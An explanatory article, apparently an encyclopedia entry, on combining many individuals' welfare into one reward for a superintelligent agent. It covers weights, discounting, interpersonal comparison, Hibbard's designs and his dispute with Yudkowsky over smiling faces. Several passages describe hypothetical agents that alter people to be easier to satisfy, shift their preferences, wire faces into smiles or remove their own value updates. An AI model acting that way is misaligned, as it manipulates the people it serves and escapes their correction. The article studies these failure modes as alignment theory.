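# Combining many individuals' welfare into one reward for a superintelligent agent: weights, discounting and population size

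## From many people's welfare to one reward: the basic parts

Welfare aggregation combines many individuals' welfare into a single number or ranking of outcomes. Welfare is how well a life, or part of it, goes for the individual living it. Economists use aggregation rules to compare taxes and public projects, and moral philosophers use them to judge when one state of the world is better than another. The best-known rule, the utilitarian one, adds up everyone's welfare. Other rules give more weight to gains for people who are badly off, and the rules also differ on whether it is good for a population to grow.

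Designers of artificial agents face the same problem. Theorists usually study agents that maximise one number, but welfare is spread across many minds and many years, in a population whose size the agent may affect. Between 2001 and 2014, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed designs for a superintelligent machine (one more capable than humans in virtually every domain) that would maximise a number based on human happiness.

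### An agent that maximises a sum

The usual model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical rewards. An agent and its environment take turns in discrete time steps. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward r_t, which is a single number. A policy is the rule that leads from everything the agent has done and observed so far to its next action. The agent looks for the policy with the largest value of

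V = E[Σ γ^t r_t] = E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …]

The E stands for expected value, which is the average over possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a robot police officer who sees a gunman aiming at a victim. Hibbard scores nine outcomes, from 0 if both die to 1 if neither is shot, and assumes probabilities for each. Shooting has an expected value of 0.764, compared with 0.36 for holding fire, so the robot shoots. It might not shoot if the same outcomes were scored differently.

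The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward's weight with each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as a present one. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is a rough measure of the agent's horizon, or how far ahead rewards still matter to it. The horizon is ten steps at γ = 0.9 and a hundred at γ = 0.99. Its duration depends on the length of a step, so at γ = 0.99 it is under two minutes if a step lasts one second and a century if a step lasts a year.

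Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put γ into the sum to avoid infinite totals, while Hibbard takes the idea of discounting from interest on money. Neither reason is about welfare, and the mathematics does not strictly require γ below 1. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also allows undiscounted sums, and counts one policy as at least as good as another if its running total stays at least as high from some step onwards.

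*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a scalar reward, being a single number, cannot represent goals that can't be compared or traded off. Hibbard accepts this limitation because an agent that prefers L to K, M to L and K to M has no best action, and because societies already make hard comparisons when they decide how much to spend on one person's schooling and another's medical care. This is a good argument that an agent needs some complete ranking in order to act, but it doesn't show that any particular ranking is right.

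### Three accounts of welfare

Before anyone can add welfare up, they have to say what it is, and each answer feeds a different number into the reward.

On the hedonist account, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the early utilitarian, measured both by intensity and duration, which fit the formula well. A person's number at each step is the intensity of their pleasure minus that of their pain, and adding the steps together accounts for duration. The closest survey measures are in *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), guidance for national statistics offices from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In one set of questions, respondents rate how happy, worried, calm or sad they felt yesterday from 0 to 10. In another, they report their pain over the past week.

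Life satisfaction is a person's own judgement of their life. The OECD asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", again on a scale from 0 to 10. According to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), close to 90% of member countries collected these data by 2023. It is unclear what adding up a person's answers over time would mean, since each answer is already a judgement of their life as a whole.

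The third account identifies welfare with satisfied preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, economists moved to it because pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed. Each outcome is assigned a number, called a utility, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. But choices between outcomes fix only their order. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 fit the same choices as 1, 10 and 1,000, yet would contribute very differently to a sum over several people. Choices between gambles narrow the possible utilities further, but they still don't determine each person's unit and zero point.

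Different accounts of welfare give a reward-maximizing agent reasons to do different things. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free, addictive drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. If every satisfied desire adds to the reward, the agent has a reason to hand out the drug. Desire theorists can reply that people also have preferences about their lives as a whole, including a preference not to be addicts. An agent rewarded for pleasure has no such reason, but it does have a reason to build Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives users delightful experiences of a life they are not actually living. If the reward adds up pleasure over time, an oyster's life also scores higher than any eighty-year human life, provided the oyster's faint pleasure lasts long enough, an example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia.

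Objective-list accounts count things such as knowledge or friendship as good for people whether or not they want them. A designer would have to build an index of these goods.

None of the survey scales marks the neutral level, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The OECD tells translators not to let its question about "worthwhile" activities become a question about whether life is worth living. That is sensible for a household survey, but it means we cannot use these scales alone to determine whether a new life adds to total welfare or subtracts from it.

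### The general form and its hidden choices

Many proposals fit one pattern. At each step,

r_t = Σ w_i f(u_{i,t}), summed over every individual i in N_t

Here u_{i,t} is the welfare of individual i at step t, w_i is that individual's weight, f is a function applied to everyone's welfare before the adding, and N_t is the set of individuals who count at that step. Together with V, this leaves five things to settle:

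1. The scale of u: which account of welfare it measures, how large a unit is for each person, and where zero lies.
2. The weights w. Equal weights of 1 give a total; weights of one over the number of people give an average.
3. The shape of f. A straight line gives the utilitarian rule. A curve that flattens as welfare rises gives a prioritarian rule, on which a gain counts for more if it goes to someone worse off.
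4. The discount factor γ.
5. Who is in N_t, including whether people who do not yet exist can enter it.

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) lists some common rules: the sum, the geometric mean (which ranks outcomes exactly as the sum does when f is a logarithm), and maximin, which counts only the welfare of the worst-off person. Maximin is not a sum, but the pattern approaches it as f bends more sharply. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) cover all these rules with a single parameter that runs from the worst-off person through the average to the best-off. Their agent receives the result as its reward, and they call the agent aligned if and only if its actions always maximise the expected discounted sum of those rewards. To make this well defined, they assume that the members of society and their utilities stay constant over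 time. That assumption may be tolerable for an agent that sets tax rates for a few years, but it leaves out much of the problem when the agent can influence births and tastes.

The pattern also assumes that we combine across people first, then time, then chance, and that only the first step uses a curve; V adds linearly over time and chance. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, use a separate parameter for each of the three. They aggregate people's power to attain a wide range of possible goals, not welfare, but the list of decisions is much the same. Their formula is also an example of how one choice can settle another. It adds up a penalty for every person, which shrinks as that person's power grows but never reaches zero, so an additional person with any finite amount of power always lowers the aggregate. This has no effect on the agent's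 choices when the group of people is fixed, but it works as a population rule when the group can change.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers cannot leave all these choices to the machine. An AI might consult society about whose views to count, but it would need to know in advance whom to consult, how to read their answers and how to combine them. Baum compares this to the extension of the vote to women, which male electorates first decided in the United States and elsewhere. Asking people does not settle γ either. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that found rates of time discounting from minus 6% to infinity, depending partly on how the researchers measured them. Baum's argument allows for a design that revises its rule later, but someone has to supply the first version, including its procedure for revision.

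### Two people, two years and one possible birth

Suppose an agent serves Ana and Ben for two years and has four plans to choose from, one of which leads to the birth of a child in the second year. The table gives everyone's welfare, with zero as the neutral level.

| Plan | Year 1: Ana, Ben | Year 2: Ana, Ben | Year 2: child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour Ana | 9, 0 | 9, 0 | – |
| Share | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | – |
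| Save | 4, 0 | 9, 9 | – |
| Child | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 9 |

The baseline rule uses equal weights, a straight-line f and γ = 0.5, and includes only Ana and Ben in N_t. This γ is unrealistically low for a year, but it keeps the sums short. Under this rule, favouring Ana scores 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 13.5. The next table gives every plan's score under the baseline rule and under variants that each change one part of it.

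| Rule | Favour Ana | Share | Save | Child | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rule | 13.5 | 12 | 13 | 11 | Favour Ana |
| Ben's scale doubled | 13.5 | 18 | 17.5 | 11 | Share |
| Ben's weight doubled | 13.5 | 18 | 17.5 | 11 | Share |
| f is the square root | 4.5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | Share |
| γ = 0.9 | 17.1 | 15.2 | 20.2 | 12.6 | Save |
| Child counts | 13.5 | 12 | 13 | 15.5 | Child |

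Every change moves the agent away from its first choice, although the facts about the four plans stay the same. The rows for Ben's scale and Ben's weight are identical because, when f is a straight line, multiplying Ben's welfare scores by a number has the same effect as multiplying his weight by that number. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) relies on this when it incorporates the weights of several principals (the people an agent acts for) into their rewards. "Everyone counts equally" is therefore not a definite instruction until the scales are also specified, because equal weights on badly matched scales count some people more than others.

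The choice of zero point for welfare can change what the agent does when the number of people can vary. Daswani and Leike note that adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing for an agent, because all its options gain equally. But adding a constant to every *person's* welfare shifts the total more for options with more people. In the last row, where the child counts, suppose that the neutral level is really at 5 on the old scale, so that everyone's score drops by 5. The child plan then totals −2 and favouring Ana totals −1.5, so the agent goes back to favouring Ana.

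### Why power raises the stakes

A weak agent with a bad rule may do little harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare two robots. One, a humanoid with untrained, random controls, falls over and lies there. The other, a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function, might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Under their conditions, the danger comes from competence. They also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes, so the result is not an argument against every use of such rewards.

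Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define optimising power precisely. As it grows, probability concentrates on the states that the agent's own value function rates highest. In one of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches, and people value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. In one of their formulas, a state's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(k × value), where k is optimising power. If all four settings start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% at k = 0, 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and 99% at k = 50. Over that range, the average value to people falls from 0.50 to less than 0.01. Cross and colleagues prove that value functions as bad as this one can pass a test that tolerates even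 a small rate of disagreement, but they do not estimate how often training would produce one.

Something similar can happen to people whom the rule leaves out. In the model of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), an agent that optimises only some of the things people care about ends up pushing the rest to their lowest possible level. If those things are the welfare of different individuals, anyone with a weight of zero faces the same risk, at least where their welfare competes for resources with that of the people the rule includes. Some of those left out will be protected by people who are included. Baum thinks excluding children might not matter much, because their parents invest heavily in them, but is far more worried about future generations.

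A powerful agent can also change the people it serves. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020) studies a setting in which people's preferences are part of the state of the world, so the agent's actions can affect what people want later. Such an agent can raise a preference-based reward by satisfying people's existing preferences or by shifting those preferences toward things that are easier to provide. It can change the number of individuals it serves, too. Baum observes that software can be copied in huge numbers, so if each copy of an AI counts as one individual, the copies could soon outweigh all humans in the sum. Baum also considers a superintelligence that governs on behalf of present-day humans, most of whom may prefer to stay as they are. Whether technologically enhanced "posthumans" ever exist could then depend on whether its designers had counted them from the start.

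## Hibbard's design for a machine that maximises human happiness

Hibbard worked on the proposal for more than a decade, and changed both what the machine would count and how it would add it up. He started from the view that laws for robots, such as Isaac Asimov's, are ambiguous and that a superintelligent machine could search them for loopholes. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed giving machines values instead. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The reward could also include predictions of future happiness and measures such as health and wealth.

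Hibbard said little in 2001 about how to combine many people's happiness, but he did warn against reducing it to a single number. A machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, since their deaths would raise the average. He proposed modelling the machine on a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed. This idea is attractive, but a machine can't maximise it until someone expresses it mathematically.

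### From happy faces to six conditions

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) made the target more precise by proposing that the machine value people's expressions of long-term life satisfaction rather than their immediate pleasure, and that its discount rate give the long term heavy weight. Hibbard preferred these expressions to a complex formula for well-being because they leave each person free to say what a good life is.

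To balance one person's happiness against another's, Hibbard borrowed from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls argued that people who did not know their own place in society would want wealth distributed in the way that most helps the worst off. By analogy, Hibbard proposed that machines should try to maximise the happiness of the least happy people. He saw that this rule causes problems if some people cannot be consoled. The machine might kill them to remove their unhappiness from the calculation, so he proposed that the dead should still count, at the worst possible value. The machine might also spend all its effort on inconsolable people and neglect everyone else. Hibbard had no remedy for this, but hoped that a superintelligence would find nobody inconsolable.

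A year later, in a mailing-list message of 7 June, Hibbard (2006) challenged a critic to show how a machine could go wrong if it met six conditions:

1. It recognises humans and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning this as humans evolve.
2. It counts people after death at the maximally unhappy value, so that it has no reason to kill the unhappy.
3. It combines people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason simply to raise or lower their number.
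4. It weights unhappiness more heavily than happiness.
5. It models every human and what makes each of them happy in the long term.
6. It models how people's interactions affect their happiness.

Hibbard had now replaced the happiness of the least happy person with an average that gave extra weight to unhappiness. The two ideas from 2005 were incompatible anyway, because if the dead count at the worst value, the first death permanently fixes the minimum there. *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard, 2008) kept the extra weight and widened the group whose welfare counts. It would require any mind with much more than normal human intelligence to value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds.

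### The dispute over smiling faces

The critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He had been objecting since at least May 2003, when he wrote that a machine rewarded for happy faces and voices could get its reward from euphoria drugs or quintillions of tiny mannequins. The machine would seem to work well until it had the power to make them. Hibbard (2003) replied the next day that this described a crude stimulus-response loop, not intelligence. He argued that a baby's simple liking for warmth and milk grows into a rich love of its mother, and that an intelligent machine's values would likewise grow into a model of happiness that includes family, freedom and meaningful work.

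In a 2006 draft chapter on the risks of AI, Yudkowsky used the 2001 column as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling human faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face, and whether a superintelligence with that reward would then tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the assumptions contradictory because they make the machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a person.

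Yudkowsky (2006), in a message of 12 June, replied that telling two images apart is easy, but what matters is which one the machine classes as a good example, and the images don't contain that information. If a training set has three smiles marked "plus" and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "minus", then "smiling human" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit every label. The two concepts give different answers only when the machine meets something like a molecular smiley face. More intelligence doesn't help, because a machine with the unwanted concept is making no factual mistake. Correction would also come too late, as Yudkowsky had explained six days earlier. A weak machine cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody marks them as wrong. Once it can make them, they vastly outnumber people's frowns.

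Hibbard had already moved away from hard-wired recognition. In a message of 5 June, Hibbard (2006) quoted a 2004 design with two sets of learning processes. The first recognises people and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree with it. The second chooses actions, and is rewarded according to the happiness that the first recognises. Hibbard relied on this design in the last reply, on 15 June 2006, arguing that people broadly agree on what is human and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as they do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them.

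Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008) that the machine must also classify agreement, so it might mass-produce objects that fit its own concept of people saying "yes, that's happiness". He added that even a perfect concept of a human smile would end badly, because a powerful machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person, but its reward could still favour either. Rewarding agreement only helps if the machine has the right concept of agreement. The example of the wired faces is harder to answer than that of the molecular faces, because the machine fails even with perfect recognition.

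Hibbard later conceded a similar point. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) wrote that the machine would maximise its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard presented this as the true error in the 2001 idea, traced the general problem to Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, who both worked on the theory of such agents, and declared the smiley-face argument moot. This error is certainly different from mistaking molecules for people, because the altered people are real and really satisfied, and the machine recognises them correctly.

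None of the six conditions rules this out. When a member of the mailing list suggested that the machine could leave people's pleasure centres switched on, Hibbard (2006) replied that most people would not recognise this as long-term life satisfaction. A subtler alteration that left people active and sociable but much easier to please would pass that test.

### One agent to learn, another to act

Hibbard published a replacement design in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* in 2012 and gave a fuller version in chapter 7 of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. It starts from a circular problem: learning human values takes a powerful AI, but a powerful AI is safe only if it already knows them. People also can't simply write their values down. Hibbard cites experiments in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed women. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph,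 and many of the men readily explained a choice they had not made. Hibbard hoped that learning values would work like translation, where programs that learn from large samples of real language do better than programs that follow linguists' rules.

The design therefore divides the work between a learning agent and an acting agent. The learning agent observes people for a period that its designers set, and then reports a model of the world that includes a model of every person. The model is a program. Out of all possible programs q, the agent reports the one with the highest value of

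P(h | q) × 4^(−|q|)

Here h is the record of everything observed so far, P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce that record, and |q| is the length of q in bits. Each additional bit divides the score by four, so a program that is ten bits longer scores higher only if it makes the record more than about a million times as probable. This favours short explanations over programs that store the data.

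The record must include actions as well as observations for the model to be accurate, but a learning agent that acted could be dangerous. Hibbard therefore uses many surrogate agents to converse with people. Each surrogate talks with only one person and does not communicate with the others, so none of them develops a model of society.

Hibbard proves that the learning agent will report its model accurately and take no other action. The agent's score depends only on a record that is complete before it reports, and it makes no predictions about what people will do with the report. The proof holds for the agent as defined, but it doesn't extend to the surrogates, which in the 2012 paper are "safe, human-level" AI agents. The design therefore assumes that safe, human-level AI is already available.

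The acting agent then predicts where its actions might lead and uses the model of each person to rate the possible futures from 0 to 1. For young children, it uses the models of their parents or guardians. The models are probabilistic, so one model can give the same future different ratings, and the agent takes the average. If the model of Ana would rate a future 0.8 with probability ¾ and 0.4 with probability ¼, her rating is 0.7. Hibbard compares this to a democracy, except that models vote in place of people, because there are far too many futures for real people to rate. Another difference is that the agent works out the consequences, so the voters only have to judge them.

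In a slightly simplified notation, the acting agent maximises

V = E[Σ γ^t r_t], where r_t = (1/|D|) Σ f(u_d(z_t)), summed over every person d in D

V, E and t have the same meanings as in the basic model of an agent. Hibbard calls r_t a utility because the agent calculates it from its model instead of receiving it from outside.

| Symbol | Meaning | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| z_t | A possible history of the world up to step t, according to the learned model | Scoring the modelled world, not the agent's own observations, gives the agent no reason to fool its sensors |
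| u_d(z_t) | The rating, from 0 to 1, that the model of person d as they are now gives to that history | Using present values gives the agent nothing to gain from altering d, and the common range keeps any one person from dominating |
| f | A function that rises throughout, but ever more slowly | The same gain counts for more when it goes to someone with a low rating |
| D, \|D\| | The people alive when the acting agent starts, from a list that its designers compile, and their number | A fixed list gives the agent no reason to create people who are easy to please |
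| γ | The discount factor, close to 1 | People's judgements of long-term consequences keep most of their weight |

This is an average, despite the 2001 warning, and Hibbard deals with the danger to unhappy people by giving the dead a rating of 0. It is also no longer strictly a measure of happiness, because Hibbard allows people to rate futures out of self-interest or altruism. The design is now closer to the preference account of welfare than to the hedonist one.

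The new design also meets part of Yudkowsky's objection. A molecular smiley face is not on the list D, and the ratings come from modelled people's answers, not from facial expressions. But much now depends on whether the ratings from the model of Ana match those Ana would give, including for futures unlike anything in the record. Many different models of her could fit the same record, just as different concepts of a smile fitted the same photographs.

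### Judging the future by present values

In Hibbard's first, simpler version, the model of each person rates a possible future using the values that the person would have by then. An agent with this reward has a reason to change people's values. In the corrected version, the agent runs two copies of the learned model, one at the present and one at the end of the possible future. It builds an interactive audiovisual simulation of a short part of that future. The model of each person as they are today then explores the simulation and rates it.

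Suppose the agent could either improve Ana's health or alter her so that an empty room delights her. Afterwards, she would rate her life at 0.8 if healthier and at 1 if altered, so the agent alters her if these later ratings count. But present-day Ana, looking at both futures, might rate better health at 0.8 and the empty room at 0.1. If her present ratings count, the agent improves her health, and nothing it does to her later can change that 0.1 rating.

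This removes one motive for altering people but doesn't forbid it. The agent will still change Ana's values if her present self highly rates a future in which they have changed. That seems right if, for instance, she wishes she were more patient. It seems much worse if she rates the future highly because she can't see what has happened to her. The simulation covers only a short interval, so she might see a cheerful woman in a pleasant house and never learn how the woman became so cheerful. Hibbard concedes that picturing a life is less accurate than living it, and expects only that people will, in the aggregate, give low ratings to catastrophes. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) still called it "an interesting question" how people would rate futures in which their values have changed.

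Present values also go out of date. In 2012 Hibbard saw risks both in updating them and in leaving them alone. By the time of the book, Hibbard had decided that the agent must relearn people's values periodically, because nobody would want today's world run on the prejudices of past centuries. But by the standard of today's ratings, the best future is usually one in which the agent keeps serving today's ratings. If γ is 0.99 and the agent updates at every step, 99% of the weight in V falls after the next update. Hibbard makes updating part of the agent's definition, so that the agent never has to choose it. Hibbard acknowledges that an agent might still calculate that it should remove the updates. A later chapter of the book offers an agent that models itself as a better way to keep the agent's calculations consistent with the updates. An agent that foresaw the updates might also make the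 reverse of the 2001 error, because it would have a reason to stop people's values from changing at all.

Later researchers have not settled whose values should count when an agent can influence those values. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), most earlier work on influence was meant to remove every incentive for it, though some influence may be legitimate. The paper examines the difficulties of choosing a definition of the best behaviour when people's reward functions can change.

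Hibbard argues in the 2012 paper that no unintended action of the acting agent will cause human extinction, because every sane person would give extinction almost the lowest possible rating. He doesn't claim to have proved that the agent is safe. If the models of people are accurate, extinction would remove nearly all the agent's future reward. But because the agent maximises an expected value, it would still accept a small enough risk of extinction in return for a large enough gain.

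Hibbard concedes that this universe lacks the resources to compute the equations exactly, so a real machine would have to approximate them. He also concedes that the design is very intrusive, since it needs a detailed model of everyone. Hibbard, whose political instincts are "somewhat libertarian", suggests a contract in which people consent to the modelling and in return have their values represented in the agent's choices.

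The 2019 essay compares the design with the one in *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell's machine also starts out uncertain about what people want and could in principle learn a separate model of each person's preferences. Hibbard took the agreement as "a form of vindication", but thought neither work had solved how to express preferences as numbers and combine them across people. The essay calls the function f "a hack" and says there seem to be no good theoretical answers.

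## Putting different minds on one scale

Hibbard's acting agent averages ratings that run from 0 to 1. This makes sense only if the step from 0 to 1 is worth the same to everybody, which we can't check by looking at people's choices.

Suppose Ann and Bob want to spend an evening together and can go to a concert, take a walk or stay at home. Ann likes the concert best and home least, and Bob has the opposite order. An economist can place the walk on each person's scale by offering gambles. If Ann finds a guaranteed walk as good as a 60% chance of the concert and a 40% chance of home, the walk lies 60% of the way up her scale. Suppose it lies halfway up Bob's.

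| | Concert | Walk | Home | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | |
| Bob's utility | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Sum | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | Walk |
| Sum with Ann's utilities × 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 1 | Concert |
| Sum with Bob's utilities × 10 | 1 | 5.6 | 10 | Home |

All three sums fit every choice Ann and Bob would make, including choices between gambles. If a utility function u fits someone's choices, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. In a sum over a fixed group, b doesn't change how outcomes are ranked, but a acts as the person's weight. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) write in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. To add utilities, we need interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements that one individual's gain is larger or smaller than another's.

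### Robbins's doubt and some replies

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that science cannot compare different people's satisfaction. If two people disagree about which of them gets more satisfaction from the same income, no experiment can settle it, because neither can observe the other's satisfaction. Robbins told the story of a high-caste Brahmin who rejected Bentham's principle of counting everyone equally, claiming to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disliked the claim but saw no way to refute it with evidence. In politics, he was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, as long as everyone understood that this was a moral assumption. *Welfare Economics* (Waldmann, 2014) describes how 20th-century economists came to treat utility as only a ranking.

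John Harsanyi, another economist, replied in the 1950s that people compare each other's welfare all the time by imagining themselves in each other's place. An observer imagines being Ann, with Ann's tastes and history, and then being Bob, with Bob's. The observer's preferences between these lives put both on one scale. Harsanyi expected well-informed observers to agree, because the same psychological laws govern everyone. But observers may carry their own tastes into the exercise, and if two of them still disagree, Robbins's objection still applies. Harsanyi also proved that, under certain assumptions, society should rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. This supports adding utilities, but the theorem leaves the weights undetermined, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, so the units must come from elsewhere.

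Shared biology is a somewhat firmer basis for comparing people's welfare. Human beings have similar nerves and similar reactions to burns, so it would be strange if one person's burns hurt a thousand times as much as another's. *Welfare comparisons within and across species* (Browning, 2023) explains why comparisons depend on assuming such similarity. If one animal's stress hormones rise twice as much as another's, it may feel worse, or its body may simply produce more hormone for the same feeling. The measurements can't distinguish the two unless we assume, for example, that hormones track feeling in the same way in both animals. That assumption is reasonable for two people, but less secure in Browning's example of a zookeeper deciding whether to spend money on a lion or on ten lungfish.

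Others hope to measure experience directly. Survey scores have the same problem, since Ann's 7 may describe the same experience as Bob's 5. Many scales for animals only rank conditions. Fischer (2025), in *Beyond ordinal scales*, describes how economists turn such rankings into quantities. One index gives an animal 0 to 4 points for violations of each of five freedoms, then divides the total by 15 and subtracts the result from 1 to get a welfare score. Severe violations of all five add up to 15 points, which gives a score of zero, and the index treats any lower score as worse than death. This provides a unit and a neutral level, but only by assuming that all five freedoms matter equally and that every point makes the same difference.

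Robbins was right that choices alone don't settle comparisons of welfare between people, but some comparisons are less arbitrary than others. Nobody seriously doubts that a broken leg is usually worse for one person than a mosquito bite is for another. But an agent with a numerical reward needs an exchange rate for every pair of individuals, including pairs about which we have almost no evidence.

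### Rules for fixing the unit

One response to the lack of evidence is to rescale everyone's utilities by a common rule. The equal-range rule, which Hibbard uses, sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. The equal-variance rule divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, so that everyone's utilities have the same spread around their own average.

Suppose Ann wants exactly one of ten options, and Bob is content with any of five others. Ann's utilities are a single 1 and nine 0s, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Bob's are five 1s and five 0s, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table adds two rules that the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli mentioned as alternatives to equal range, to show that equal range is arbitrary.

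| What the rule makes equal for everyone | Ann's option | Each of Bob's five | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (equal range) | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Standard deviation (equal variance) | 3.3 | 2 | Ann's |
| Average minus worst (Sen) | 10 | 2 | Ann's |
| Best minus average (Sepielli) | 1.1 | 2 | One of Bob's |

MacAskill and colleagues judge such rules by whether they give everyone "equal say". They apply the idea mainly to rival moral theories, but the mathematics is the same for people. They think someone who loves one option and is indifferent among the rest should have as much say as someone who hates one option and is indifferent among the rest. They reject the last two rules because each favours one of these people over the other. They reject equal range because it ignores everything between the extremes. If the agent chose at random, Bob would be content half the time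 and Ann only one time in ten. Equal variance makes up for this by giving Ann's one wish more weight. They show that equal say leads to equal variance under some natural assumptions, although other assumptions lead to equal range.

Equal variance has its own weakness, because it depends on how we list the options. If Ann's option comes in five colours that nobody cares about, the list grows to fourteen. Ann and Bob now each like five of the fourteen, so their standard deviations are equal and the agent is indifferent between them. Equal range gives a tie both before and after the colours are added. To prevent such effects, somebody must decide how much each option contributes to the spread. MacAskill and colleagues suggest using the probabilities that the decision-maker gave to the options before learning anything about the world. A machine's designers would have to supply those probabilities.

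The result also depends on whether the agent rescales utilities for each decision. Equal-range scaling gives each person's favourite option 1 and their least favourite 0, so when there are only two options, adding utilities is the same as majority voting. Suppose Ann ranks three plans A, B, C, Bob ranks them B, C, A and Cara ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, so an agent choosing between two plans at a time can switch from A to C to B and back to A. Using one fixed scale for all the decisions the agent might face avoids this cycle and lets some decisions matter more to a person than others. But it requires knowing how each outcome compares with everything else that could ever happen to that person.

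The worst fault of equal range is that it gives less weight to people's pain if they can suffer more. Suppose we did know people's true welfare, and that Cara and Dan can both reach 10 at best. Dan's worst possible state is −10, but Cara has a nerve disorder that can take her down to −100. Equal range divides Dan's gains by 20 and Cara's by 110. Curing Dan's headache, worth 2 units, then adds 0.1 to the sum, while ending one of Cara's attacks, worth 10 units, adds only about 0.09, so the agent treats Dan instead of Cara. Equal variance has the same fault wherever severe attacks widen the spread of her utilities.

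Both rules also reward exaggeration. If Ann honestly rates three plans 1, 0.8 and 0, and Bob honestly rates them 0.5, 1 and 0, the second plan beats the first by 1.8 to 1.5. If Ann instead reports 0 for the second plan, its total falls to 1 and she gets her favourite. Bob can respond by reporting 0 for the first plan, which produces a tie, but the ratings then contain no information about compromises. In the example with ten options, Bob can turn his defeat under equal variance into a tie by pretending to want only one of his five. Hibbard's agent learns its ratings by observing people, which makes lying harder, but people who understood the system would still have a reason to act more desperate than they were.

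MacAskill and colleagues distinguish several purposes such a rule might serve. One is to measure how strong people's preferences really are. Another is to share influence fairly, even if the real strengths differ or there is no fact about them. Equal range seems wrong for Cara and Dan as a measurement, but it is easier to defend as a way of sharing influence, much as each voter gets one vote however strongly they feel.

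### The utility monster

An agent can give equal weight to each individual, by putting every mind's welfare on the same range, or to each unit of welfare, by adding the actual amounts regardless of who has them. If humans have roughly similar capacities for welfare, the two methods give similar results. They give very different results for Robert Nozick's imagined "utility monster", which gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose, so utilitarians seem committed to letting everyone "be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

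Suppose a loaf of bread is worth 1 unit to a person and 1,000 to the monster, however many loaves it has eaten. Equal weight per unit gives the monster every loaf. Under equal weight per individual, the monster's entire range of welfare counts as much as one person's, so it cannot outweigh a crowd. Most people will prefer equal weight per individual when they imagine the monster eating bread, but not when they imagine it in pain. If its agony really is a thousand times worse than any human's, an agent that counts it as one person's agony leaves out nearly all of it. But under equal weight per unit, people may starve for the sake of gains they never share. Equal weight per unit also gives individuals a strong incentive to claim a huge capacity for welfare, as the Brahmin in Robbins's story does.

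Derek Parfit replied to Nozick that we can't really imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human lives, so we have reason to distrust our reaction to Nozick's utility monster. But he added that large numbers of ordinary lives, which are easy to imagine, produce similar results.

### Digital minds that need very little

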